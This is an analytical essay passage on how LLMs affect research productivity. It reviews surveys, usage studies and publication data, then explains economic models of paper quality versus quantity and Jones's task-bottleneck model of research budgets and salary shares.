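The study also found that after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to people who came through Google. They also opened slightly newer and less cited papers. Researchers who adopted LLMs likewise cited works that were about four and a half months younger on average and had 2.3% less citation impact. These shifts are small, but they go against the fear that LLMs would send everybody to the same famous papers, which Chu and Evans found was already happening in large fields.

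### Newer evidence from surveys and usage records

This evidence is old by the standards of AI. The last preprints in the study date from June 2024, and the detector was trained to recognize text from GPT-3.5. Kusumegi and colleagues point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and tools that carry out long literature searches came too late to affect their data. They expect later effects to be much larger.

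Newer figures come from surveys and from AI companies' records of how people use their products. Google's study, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialized scientific AI models, and a survey. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with one of the study's leaders. Fifteen of the study's 18 authors work at Google or Google DeepMind, and the other three belong to MIT FutureTech.

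Nearly half of the researchers in the survey used AI every day. On average they estimated that it saved them almost 7 hours a week, and said they spent most of that time on more research. If a week's work used to take 40 hours and now takes 33, output per hour has risen by 21%, which is within the range for preprints. But if they forgot to subtract, say, 2 hours spent checking what the AI produced, the true saving is 5 hours and the rise is 14%.

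The researchers reported spending a substantial amount of time verifying AI output, and nearly half said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. An LLM can suggest ten experiments in a minute, but someone still has to run them. Estimating how much such bottlenecks slow down a whole field requires a model of how the tasks fit together.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a similar study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji 2026), which analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Shan works at OpenAI, Chatterji works at OpenAI and Duke University, and Liao is a Berkeley researcher and paid OpenAI contractor. Over half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading or writing. Scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its answers to about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

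Participants in an OpenAI pilot estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken them nearly twice as long without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) points out that this estimate is self-reported and that the pilot had no control group. The participants were also enthusiasts with free access to one of OpenAI's most expensive subscriptions.

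*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of Nature's coverage, reports that 251 of the scientists answered the survey. They thought that coding would have taken almost three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas twice as long. About 45% said that the time spent checking or correcting answers limited how useful the tool was. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville objected that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it than most.

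The two surveys would be consistent if the scientists in OpenAI's survey were thinking only of the work they do with AI. Halving the time for all the work in a 40-hour week would save 20 hours, not 7. But if AI halves the time for only 14 hours of that work, it saves 7 hours, and the other 26 hours take as long as before. AI would then make some tasks twice as fast and the whole week about a fifth more productive. The two groups were very different, though, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

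Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (November 2026) examines 207,000 research sessions, and its team includes the company's own economists. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions with the Claude chatbot and 48.1% with Claude Code, a programming tool, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Researchers spend an estimated 27.6% of their time on data analysis. They used Claude less for developing ideas and gathering data, which they ranked as more important to their results.

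The study also includes an economic model. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the model estimates that research output in statistics and computer science would about double with present AI, and would be up to 15 or 16 times as high if AI did everything except physical work. The study stresses that these are scenarios, which assume researchers make full use of the tools. Nobody has observed an increase of that size in published work.

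### Total output across science

If millions of researchers had become much more productive, total research output should have risen noticeably. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They wanted partly to test a concern that Hao and colleagues had raised in *Nature*, that AI helps individual scientists at the expense of science as a whole.

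For each measure, they fitted one straight line to the years up to 2022 and another to the years after, and tested whether the slope had changed. Most trends continued. Papers kept getting longer in most fields, teams kept growing, and the range of topics barely changed in most fields once the researchers had removed standard publishing text, such as license notices.

The paper's section on "productivity" measures the total number of papers from each region, not papers per author. The trends in these totals did change, most of all in computer science.

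| Where the authors work | Yearly increase in computer science papers, 2015–2022 | Yearly increase after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1,030 | 4,536 |
| North America | 1,202 | 3,501 |
| More than one continent | 945 | 2,760 |
| Europe | 975 | 2,099 |

Growth also sped up significantly in physics papers from Asia and North America, and in mathematics papers from Asia. Bekkerman and colleagues link the changes in computer science and physics to LLMs. I doubt this for computer science, because AI research is a large part of the field and has attracted many new people and a lot of money since 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues included the core AI subfields, which Kusumegi and colleagues left out for this reason.

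The study's findings of no break are weaker evidence than its 2.5 million papers might suggest, because each test uses only 11 yearly figures, three of them from after 2022, and so can miss large changes. In the life sciences, the yearly increase in papers from Asia rose from about 1,050 to 3,180, which fell just short of counting as a break. The researchers attribute that jump to recovery from the pandemic, which is plausible, but yearly totals can't separate a recovery from an effect of LLMs that began at the same time.

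The study found that the growth of reference lists in health sciences rose from 0.9 to 2.6 references a year, possibly because LLMs made it easier to find papers to cite. It also found 796 words, such as "underscore", that became much more common after 2022. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply, as models changed and people learned to recognize it. This makes it harder to repeat the preprint study on recent papers, because a detector based on words GPT-3.5 overused will miss a growing share of LLM writing.

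Larger teams can also raise the number of papers per author without raising the total. If teams grow from four people to five while the number of researchers and the number of papers stay the same, each person's name appears on 25% more papers. In computer science papers from Asia, the average number of authors rose by 0.22 a year before 2022 and by 0.31 a year afterward. The preprint study credits each paper to every author, so larger teams could account for part of its gain.

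A real gain for individual researchers could be too small to see in total output. If a third of a field's authors use LLMs and each of them produces 15% more, the field's output rises by 5%. The number of articles published worldwide grew by more than 5% in an average year between 2016 and 2022, when hardly any researchers had used an LLM.

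## Why saved time may go into more papers instead of better ones

A researcher who saves ten hours with an LLM can spend them improving the current paper or starting the next one. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show why researchers may start the next one, even if the AI never makes a mistake. Many people hope for better papers instead, since AI could take over the tedious work and leave more time to think.

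Researchers may use the time AI saves to write more papers instead of better ones because of opportunity cost, which is what they could have gained by spending the same hours on their next best project. When AI makes research faster, they gain more from an hour on the next project, so they give up more by spending that hour polishing the current one.

### Discovery, required work and discretionary work

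In the model, a project can involve three kinds of work:

- Discovery takes a fixed time s. The researcher forms a hypothesis, runs some experiments and looks at the early results. At the end, the researcher knows the project's value v, the most it could be worth.
- Required work takes a time a. This is the minimum for a publishable paper, such as making figures, proofreading and submitting.
- Discretionary work takes a time b, which the researcher chooses. It includes follow-up experiments, deeper statistics and ruling out other explanations.

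After discovery, the researcher can drop the project and start another. A finished paper is worth the project's full value, v, times the paper's thoroughness, which is the share of that value the researcher has extracted. Thoroughness is zero until the required work is done, then rises toward 1, with each extra hour adding less than the one before.

The researcher wants as much value per unit of time as possible over a long series of projects:

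λ = average value per project / average time per project

Dropped projects count in both averages, because they use up discovery time and produce nothing.

To achieve this, the researcher should keep improving a paper until another hour would add no more than λ, and drop any project that would return less than λ per hour needed to finish it. Biologists use the same mathematics for animals looking for food. A bird should leave a bush once its rate of picking berries there falls below its overall average, counting the time it spends flying between bushes. If the bushes are closer together, the bird leaves more berries on each.

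Duede and colleagues derive three results:

- **Faster discovery makes researchers choosier but less thorough.** Looking for another project costs less, so a mediocre one is less worth finishing. Because λ is higher, researchers also stop polishing sooner.
- **Faster required work makes them less choosy and less thorough.** The higher λ counts against weak projects, but those projects also become cheaper to publish, and the second effect always wins.
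- **Faster discretionary work makes them more thorough.** λ rises here too, but the return on polishing rises more. The effect on choosiness can go either way.

Saving time on each paper can make weaker projects worth publishing. Suppose a researcher publishes a paper every ten months, and the weakest project worth publishing takes four months to write up. If AI cuts the work required for each paper by one month, each month of the researcher's time becomes about 10% more valuable. Four months of writing are then worth as much as 4.4 months were before, but the month saved more than makes up for the difference. The weak project is now clearly worth publishing, and so are some weaker ones.

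For the third result, suppose polishing takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 10% faster. Then λ rises by only about 4%, so polishing becomes more attractive relative to starting something new.

The next table gives an example in which project values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, discovery and required work each take one unit of time, and thoroughness is 1 − e^(−b). In each row after the first, AI doubles the speed of one kind of work.

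| Work that AI speeds up | Share of projects published | Thoroughness of a project worth 0.8 | Papers per unit of time | Value per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 83% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Discovery | 47% | 79% | +23% | +27% |
| Required work | 65% | 81% | +24% | +14% |
| Discretionary work | 63% | 90% | +20% | +26% |

The number of papers rises by about the same amount in all three cases, but the value created rises by different amounts. A funder who saw only the 20 to 24% increase in papers would overestimate the gain in value if AI had mainly sped up required work, and underestimate it in the other two cases.

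Whether saved time goes into more papers or better ones probably depends on the field. Duede and colleagues expect AI to help mostly with finding good projects in some technical fields, and mostly with analysis and writing in fields that depend on fieldwork. An anthropologist who has spent a year in a village can use AI to write up more of the notes, but can't use it to quickly find a better project.

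### A worked case with equal projects

The arithmetic is simpler if every project is worth 1. Researchers then have no reason to be choosy, and s and a matter only through their sum. The researcher chooses b to maximize

(1 − e^(−b)) / (s + a + b)

and the best choice satisfies e^b = 1 + s + a + b. Suppose AI cuts the time for discovery and required work from 2 to 1.

| | s + a = 2 | s + a = 1 | Change |
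|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary work per paper (b) | 1.51 | 1.15 | −24% |
| Total time per paper | 3.51 | 2.15 | −39% |
| Papers per unit of time | 0.285 | 0.466 | +63% |
| Value per paper | 0.778 | 0.682 | −12% |
| Total value per unit of time | 0.222 | 0.318 | +43% |

Each paper is worse, so counting papers overstates the benefit by about half. The researcher still produces 43% more value in the same time.

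Very little of that benefit comes from making the papers less thorough. If the researcher had kept b at 1.51, the papers would have been as good as before, and both output and total value would have risen by 40%. Less thorough papers add only three percentage points to the rise in total value. Because the researcher gains so little from them, even modest harm to other people could make them the worse choice for society.

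### Rewards, errors and readers

The model assumes that researchers' rewards match the value of their work, but universities often reward the number of papers instead. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* explains that this happens because even good scholars struggle to judge work outside their own specialty. As a promotion case moves from a department to a university committee and then to senior administrators, the reviewers know less and less about the field, but they can all understand a paper count.

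Suppose researchers in the worked case also get a flat bonus for every paper, worth half as much as the reward for extracting a project's full value. The same time saving then raises the number of papers by 96% and lowers the value of each by 35%. Total value still rises, but by 27% instead of 43%. If universities rewarded only the number of papers, researchers would do no discretionary work.

Duede and colleagues also assume that AI saves time without adding errors and costs almost nothing, so that they can separate the effects of speed from those of faulty tools. In the worked case, undetected errors would cancel the gain if they reduced each paper's value by about 30%. A tool that checks spelling is unlikely to do that much harm, but one that analyzes data for someone who can't check the result plausibly could.

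The model also leaves out the people who have to review and read the papers. If each paper takes them effort equivalent to 11% of a project's full value, society would do better if researchers stayed as thorough as before. At 53%, the extra reading would cancel the entire gain from faster research. Readers may also have no extra time. If they can read only as many papers as they used to, and choose among them at random, they learn 12% less than before AI, because each paper contains less. Good search tools or summaries could prevent this by helping readers find the best papers.

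Finally, the model holds institutions fixed. That assumption is reasonable for a few years, since researchers can change their habits much faster than universities can change their promotion rules. But funders and universities can change the incentives later, for example by judging a few papers closely instead of counting them all.

### What happened at one management journal

Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal whose editors studied its records. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Most studies cover only papers posted online or published in journals, but this one also includes submissions the journal rejected.

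The journal received 42% more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the figure may understate the rise since ChatGPT's release. For comparison, submissions rose by 20% during the pandemic.

To find out how much of the growth in submissions came from AI, Gartenberg and colleagues ran the abstracts through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text was written by AI. Pangram rated nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT as human-written, which suggests that it raises few false alarms. After ChatGPT's release, the number of submissions with little or no AI text fell, while the number with more AI text rose enough to offset that fall and account for nearly all of the growth.

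AI is not necessarily the reason for all the additional papers, because some authors who would have submitted a paper anyway now write it with an LLM, which moves the paper from one group to the other. The detector can identify who used AI to write, but not which papers would never have been written without it.

The editors were much less interested in papers that were mostly AI-written. The last column is calculated from the journal's figures and counts only papers that editors had rejected or invited authors to revise.

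| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Rejected, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 88% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 86% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 94% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 96% |

Light use of AI did no visible harm. The slightly better results in the 15–30% group could easily be due to chance. Above 30%, a paper's prospects got steadily worse, and differences in readability explained only a small part of this.

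Relying on AI may have made these papers worse, or authors with weak papers may be more likely to rely on it. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer predicted rejection. This favors the second explanation, although few authors submit often enough for the comparison to be a strong test. The distinction matters little for editors, since someone has to read the papers either way.

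The model predicts that when required work takes less time, researchers will submit projects they would once have dropped. The pattern fits that prediction, but it also fits other explanations, such as new authors entering the field. The journal has no record of the papers that people used to abandon.

Gartenberg and colleagues also tested whether incentives matter. The University of Texas at Dallas ranks business schools by how much they publish in a list of 24 business journals, including *Organization Science*. After the list came out in 2005, some schools began publishing much more in those journals, which suggests that they reward such papers. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had published about as much before 2005 but responded less to the list.

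After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the average responsive school rose by about 1.2 papers a year more than those from the school it was matched with. All of the difference came from papers that scored above 15% for AI text. When the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference shrank to about 0.8 papers a year and the evidence was weaker.

The test is clever because it sorts schools by what they did before LLMs existed. But a school that responded strongly to a ranking in 2005 may differ from its match in other ways, such as growing faster or hiring younger faculty. Gartenberg and colleagues also call their measure of incentives noisy.

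Unpaid editors did much of the extra work. The journal raised the number of deputy editors, who do the first screening, from six to eleven, and some handle over 250 manuscripts a year. The number of active senior editors grew from about 30 to 60. Over 30% of reviews now show some use of AI, and heavily AI-written reviews discuss theory more and data less than human reviews of the same papers. The screening has worked so far, and nearly all the papers the journal publishes have abstracts that score as human-written.

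Saving time on required work can have a much larger effect where the data are free and the method is routine. NHANES, an American health survey, lets anyone test whether a vitamin level, for example, is associated with a disease. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites research that found a roughly 47-fold increase in such papers around the time LLMs became widely available. Follow-up work found hundreds of papers that tested exactly the same pairs of factors as others, and this duplication increased seventeen-fold between 2022 and 2024. Testing the same link again on the same survey adds much less than testing it in different data, which could be a useful check.

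### Scientists who use AI as a research method

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI helps individual scientists more than it helps science. The researchers studied 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI in the research itself, for example to classify medical images.

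Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI took 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from a field and measured the distance from each batch's center to its farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers.

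Hao and colleagues also found 22% less engagement between scientists whose work built on the same AI paper. Suppose ten papers cite the same earlier work, and in nine of the 45 possible pairs, one paper also cites the other. A 22% drop would leave about seven such pairs. They call this pattern "lonely crowds" because many people work on the same popular problem without responding to each other, which makes duplication more likely.

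Their explanation is that AI needs data, so researchers who use it work on topics where data are plentiful. Topics whose papers mention data more often had a larger share of AI papers, and this link grew stronger with each generation of AI. A topic's earlier citations and level of funding made almost no difference to its share of AI papers.

### How much of this AI caused

Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have better training, more money or more ambitious colleagues. The threefold difference in papers is therefore not an estimate of how many more papers a typical scientist would publish by adopting AI.

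Another problem with the comparison is that it counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, so scientists who publish more are more likely to be counted. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, regardless of its author, a scientist with one paper would have a 0.75% chance of counting as an AI user, while one with 30 papers would have a 20% chance. The same problem inflated the first estimates of how much LLMs raise the number of preprints.

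In their supplement, Hao and colleagues make a fairer comparison by matching 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers a year and receiving 24.45% more citations.

| Comparison | Papers per year | Citations per year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI users against all other scientists | 202% more | 384% more |
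| AI users against scientists with similar early records | 10% more | 24% more |

Even the smaller differences may not be entirely due to AI. A scientist who learns machine learning in their third year may also have just joined a better laboratory. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

The finding on topics may not apply to science as a whole, because it compares AI papers, which are under 1% of the total, with other papers. If scientists write AI papers in addition to their other work, the overall range of science doesn't shrink. It would shrink only if AI drew people away from topics with little data, which is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those citing other papers.

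*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) also found similar differences between AI papers and the rest, across 227 million works published from 1960 to 2024. Research that used AI as a method was concentrated in fewer topics and received more citations. In most fields, journals also retracted it more often, though not in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering.

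Most of this evidence is about machine learning before LLMs. Only about 12% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' data appeared in 2023 or later. The patterns among those papers were similar, but the period was too short to study careers. Neither this study nor Ding and colleagues' study of novelty can detect researchers who used an LLM only as an assistant.

### Whether LLMs narrow science too

There is little reason to expect LLMs to narrow research in the same way, because an LLM can explain an unfamiliar field to anyone, while an image classifier is useless without images. Bekkerman and colleagues saw little sign of such narrowing in most fields.

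*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found that they were publishing in a wider range of fields. The average number of fields a scientist published in each year rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

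The sample includes only people with at least three papers from 2023 to 2025, which makes those years look busier and could make them look more varied. But the increase in variety remained after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers. Self-selection is also a problem here, because scientists whose later papers showed the most signs of AI writing were already working in more fields before ChatGPT. The gap widened afterward, so LLMs may have strengthened their existing habit of working across fields.

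The effect may also depend on how capable the AI is. In the economic model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. Only highly capable AI leads them to more novel work. The same paper cites a study by Hill and Stein, which found that AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, shifted basic research toward proteins whose structures had been unknown. AI tools that need existing data can narrow research to areas that have it, but a tool that supplies missing data can widen research.

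### Fewer junior scientists per team

Of Hao and colleagues' findings, the one about team size bears most directly on salaries. Papers that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, 31% fewer than the 2.89 on other papers. They had an average of 3.58 established scientists, only 11% fewer than the 4.01 on other papers. The researchers classified scientists as junior if they had never been listed as a paper's last author, from which they inferred that those scientists had not yet led a project.

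If AI caused this difference, it would affect the students and postdocs whose pay takes up most of the salary budget in many laboratories. But a study that analyzes existing data needs fewer people than one that involves breeding mice, with or without AI. People who use AI also become project leaders sooner, so they spend less time in the junior group. The matched comparison, which reduced the difference in papers from 202% to 10%, did not cover team size, so nobody knows how much of the 31% would remain after similar matching.

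Evidence on team size since ChatGPT's release is mixed. *Return of the solo author* (2026) finds that the share of papers with a single author, which had been falling for years, then leveled off or began to rise. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites one study that found smaller teams among authors who are not native English speakers, and another that found AI shifting resources toward larger teams. Bekkerman and colleagues found that average team size kept growing. These results can all be true, because a few more people can work alone while other teams get bigger.

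Zheng and colleagues analyzed statements of each author's contributions in 137,120 papers. Between 2022 and 2025, the average number of roles per author fell from 4.78 to 4.56, mainly because fewer authors shared the same role. More papers listed someone who wrote software or validated results, and fewer listed someone who obtained funding, managed data or supervised. The changes are small, and authors don't always describe their contributions accurately, but the findings suggest that teams have begun to divide their work differently.

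## How much cheaper tasks speed up progress, and what happens to the salary share

A laboratory that adopts AI may need fewer people for the tasks AI takes over and more people for the tasks that remain. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, one of the two economists who estimated that a dollar of research produces about $13 of benefits, models which effect is larger. In his model, a laboratory, firm or institute divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest possible progress. "Progress" can be anything a funder wants more of, such as years of life or the productivity of an industry.

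### Three numbers

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do too. Three numbers determine the result:

- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.
- C is the machines' cost advantage, or how much more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person, averaged over the tasks machines do. If C were below 1, nobody would use the machines.
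- θ (theta) describes the strength of bottlenecks. At θ = 1 the tasks simply add up, so a surplus of one makes up for a shortage of another. The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks hold back the whole project.

Jones estimates that θ is about −1 in the median field. Progress then depends on the harmonic average of productivity across tasks, which stays close to the lowest value. The ordinary average of 1 and 3 is 2, but the harmonic average is 1.5. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) said that if a laboratory became infinitely productive at half of its tasks and stayed at 1 on the rest, the harmonic average would be only 2.

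The formulas take three steps. The first turns θ into a more convenient number, b, which is 1/2 when θ is −1:

b = θ / (θ − 1)

The second adds up how much money the tasks call for, counting a task that people do as 1:

K = γ / C^b + (1 − γ)

The third gives the results:

progress per dollar = 1 / K^(1/b)

salary share = (1 − γ) / K

Progress here is relative to that of a laboratory where people do everything. With θ = −1, K is γ/√C + (1 − γ), and progress per dollar is 1/K².

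The square root comes from the best way to divide the money. Suppose a machine does a task for a quarter of what a person would cost. The laboratory should spend half as much on that task as on an equally important task that people do. Because the machine's work is four times cheaper, the laboratory still gets twice as much work on that task as on the human one. Buying more would add little because the human tasks would limit the project's progress, so the rest of the savings should go to those tasks.

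### One budget, four outcomes

Jones starts by assuming that machines do half the tasks and account for a third of the budget. Salaries make up roughly the other two thirds in American and OECD statistics. At θ = −1, these figures imply that machines are four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do. So K is 0.5/2 + 0.5 = 0.75, and salaries are 0.5/0.75, or 67%, of the budget.

If the machines become 25 times better at the same tasks, C rises from 4 to 100 and K falls to 0.55. Progress rises by a factor of (0.75/0.55)², about 1.9, and the salary share rises to 0.5/0.55, or 91%. The next table applies the formulas to a budget of $1 million.

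| Case | γ | C | Salaries | Machines | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 4 | $667,000 | $333,000 | 1 |
| Better machines | 50% | 100 | $909,000 | $91,000 | 1.9 |
| More tasks automated | 90% | 4 | $182,000 | $818,000 | 1.9 |
| Both | 90% | 100 | $526,000 | $474,000 | 15.6 |
| Both, and nearly every task | 99% | 100 | $92,000 | $908,000 | 47 |
| Both, and every task | 100% | 100 | $0 | $1,000,000 | 56 |

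Better machines and wider automation speed up progress by the same amount in the second and third rows, but salaries take 91% of the budget with better machines and 18% with wider automation. Better machines need less money for their own tasks, which leaves more for people, while wider automation removes tasks that people were paid to do. Someone planning a salary budget therefore needs to know how many kinds of work the AI can do, rather than how good it is.

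Together, the two changes can also leave the salary share unchanged. If machines become 25 times better and their share of tasks rises to 83%, salaries still get 67% of the budget, while progress rises ninefold. So the steady salary share at American universities since 2010 doesn't show that machines have changed little over that period.

Each result can take less work even when the salary share rises. With better machines alone, the laboratory spends 36% more on salaries and makes 86% more progress, so a given amount of progress takes 27% less paid time. If the machines also do 90% of the tasks, the same amount of progress takes 95% less paid time.

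### Why AI has to take over new tasks

Making AI better at the tasks it already does has limited effects. If the laboratory's machines became infinitely good at their half of the tasks, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25, and salaries would take nearly the whole budget. If AI did only half of the machines' work, and other equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges did the rest, infinitely good AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

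A typical university laboratory has even less to gain this way, because it spends so little on computing. Suppose computing takes 2% of its budget. Even if computers became infinitely good at the tasks the laboratory already uses them for, progress would rise by about 4%. Nearly all of AI's benefit therefore has to come from tasks people do now.

Jones calculates that, from the same starting point, AI that could take over only a quarter of people's current tasks would speed up progress fourfold at most, however good it was. If it could take over 90% of them, the limit would be 225-fold. Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. To do that, AI would have to take over about half of people's tasks and do them almost infinitely well, or take over 80% of them with machines about ten times better than today's.

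Much smaller speed-ups would still matter. Jones points out that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times as high as today, instead of about 15 times.

All these multiples describe the initial speed-up. If progress gets harder as a field advances, as Bloom and colleagues found for growth rates, the longer-run gain will be smaller.

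### How strong the bottlenecks are

The value of −1 comes from earlier work by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor, who estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it was below zero in all of them. However, they studied how a team's results depend on the people in it, and Jones acknowledges that they didn't use differences in what machines can do.

People in a team can often cover for each other, as when one coauthor runs the statistical tests because the other is bad at statistics. A language model can't replace the mice an experiment needs, so the bottlenecks between machines and people may be stronger than those between colleagues. Or they may be weaker, because one AI system can move between tasks that would each need a different specialist.

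Jones gives other reasons to expect strong bottlenecks. One is that research is often sensitive to mistakes. A model that answers 98% of exam questions correctly gets an excellent grade, but a rocket with 2% of its parts broken won't fly. Another is that some tools have already improved enormously without speeding up progress to match. Jones estimates that the matrix calculation behind one large statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly that much.

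According to Jones's talk, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 100 quadrillion-fold in five decades, while productivity in the whole economy has roughly tripled. This shows that bottlenecks exist, but not how strong they are. Even at θ = 0, which means much weaker bottlenecks, a tripling would fit the model if computers did only about 3% of the economy's tasks. Computers surely do more than that now, though they did much less for most of the period.

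The next table repeats the main calculation for other values of θ. Each row starts with machines doing half the tasks and salaries taking 67% of the budget.

| Bottlenecks | Better machines: progress | Salary share | Better machines and 90% automation: progress | Salary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (θ = −0.5) | 2.1 | 85% | 25.8 | 39% |
| Median field (θ = −1) | 1.9 | 91% | 15.6 | 53% |
| As strong as possible | 1.5 | 98% | 6.4 | 85% |

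The speed-up from doing both depends heavily on θ, so the figure of 15.6 is too uncertain to plan around. The direction of the change in the salary share is more reliable. Better machines raise the share when θ is below zero, leave it unchanged at zero, and lower it above zero. Unless bottlenecks are much weaker than every estimate so far, better tools for a fixed set of tasks make salaries a larger part of the budget.

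This is what Jones means by "Bottlenecks save labor". Jones also expects teams to get smaller, because researchers can give an AI work they used to give a research assistant. The two predictions are compatible, because a funder can spend more on salaries in total if each project needs fewer people but the budget pays for many more projects. Assistants and students may still lose out, but the model wouldn't show this because it treats all researchers as equally good at everything and doesn't distinguish between their salaries.

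### If pay rises with demand

The model takes pay as given. Jones defends this because research and development is only about 3% of the economy, so changes in research should have little effect on wages in general. But neuroscientists take many years to train, so funders can't quickly hire more of them if every laboratory wants them at once.

If the number of researchers in a field is fixed and machines become 25 times better at their half of the tasks, laboratories bid against each other for the people who can do the other half. In the worked budget, pay rises by 38%, and progress also rises by 38% instead of 86%. The salary share is about the same as before, at 92%, but the extra money goes to higher pay for the same people.

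This would probably happen in the first years after a large improvement in tools. Later, higher pay could attract more people to the field, and the results would move back toward those in the first table. If automation spread to most tasks in the meantime, laboratories would want fewer researchers, and pay could fall.

### Tasks that appear, and tasks that disappear

The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, which the economist Bronwyn Hall questioned in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"* (Hall, 2025). Jones cites Hall's example of particle physics, where computers vastly improved some central tasks but people still do a large share of the important work. One reason is that new tools can create new tasks for people.

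Particle physics had an early case of this in the 1950s. After Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber, which shows the paths of particles as trails of bubbles, physicists could photograph about a hundred times as many interesting events. The work of measuring the photographs then fell far behind.

A few new tasks can make a large difference. A project might have ten equally important tasks, five done by people and five by machines. AI then takes over four of the human tasks, and all machines become 25 times better, as in the fourth row of the first table. If someone now has to check the machines' output, and this is as much work as one of the old tasks, the speed-up falls from 15.6 to 6.7, and salaries take 69% of the budget, slightly more than before AI.

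Checking is a realistic example because the researchers in Google's survey already spent substantial time on it. Jones notes that this is why AI that could reliably check its own work would matter a great deal.

A task can also stop slowing research because it is no longer needed, as when a new method makes an experiment unnecessary. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek suggest in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that the bottleneck analysis may miss some of the ways AI could speed up science. They point to work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan on algorithms that turn researchers' hunches into testable hypotheses.

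A similar model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti predicts that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey makes the broader complaint that nothing in this model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognized all of its parts. The same is true of Benjamin Jones's model, which treats AI as one more machine, like a centrifuge.

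That generality is mostly a strength, because the formulas work for any tool. But it also means the model can't predict how many tasks AI will take over, which is what optimists and pessimists mainly disagree about. Someone who expects AI to do every task can accept all of Jones's equations and still expect enormous progress, since no human tasks would be left to slow it down.

The share of tasks can be measured, at least in part. Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. Its designers split the work into 8,316 separately graded parts, and the best system succeeded at 21% of them in 2025. That figure is badly out of date, but repeating the test with current models and recording the cost of each part would give estimates of both γ and C.

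### Reorganizing a laboratory around its slowest step

Laboratories can reorganize their work to ease bottlenecks, as factories did after they got electricity. At first, factory layouts still depended on belts and pulleys that carried power from a central steam engine. Soft Machines' *Productivity and artificial intelligence* explains that giving every machine its own motor took time, and that productivity may even have fallen during the change.

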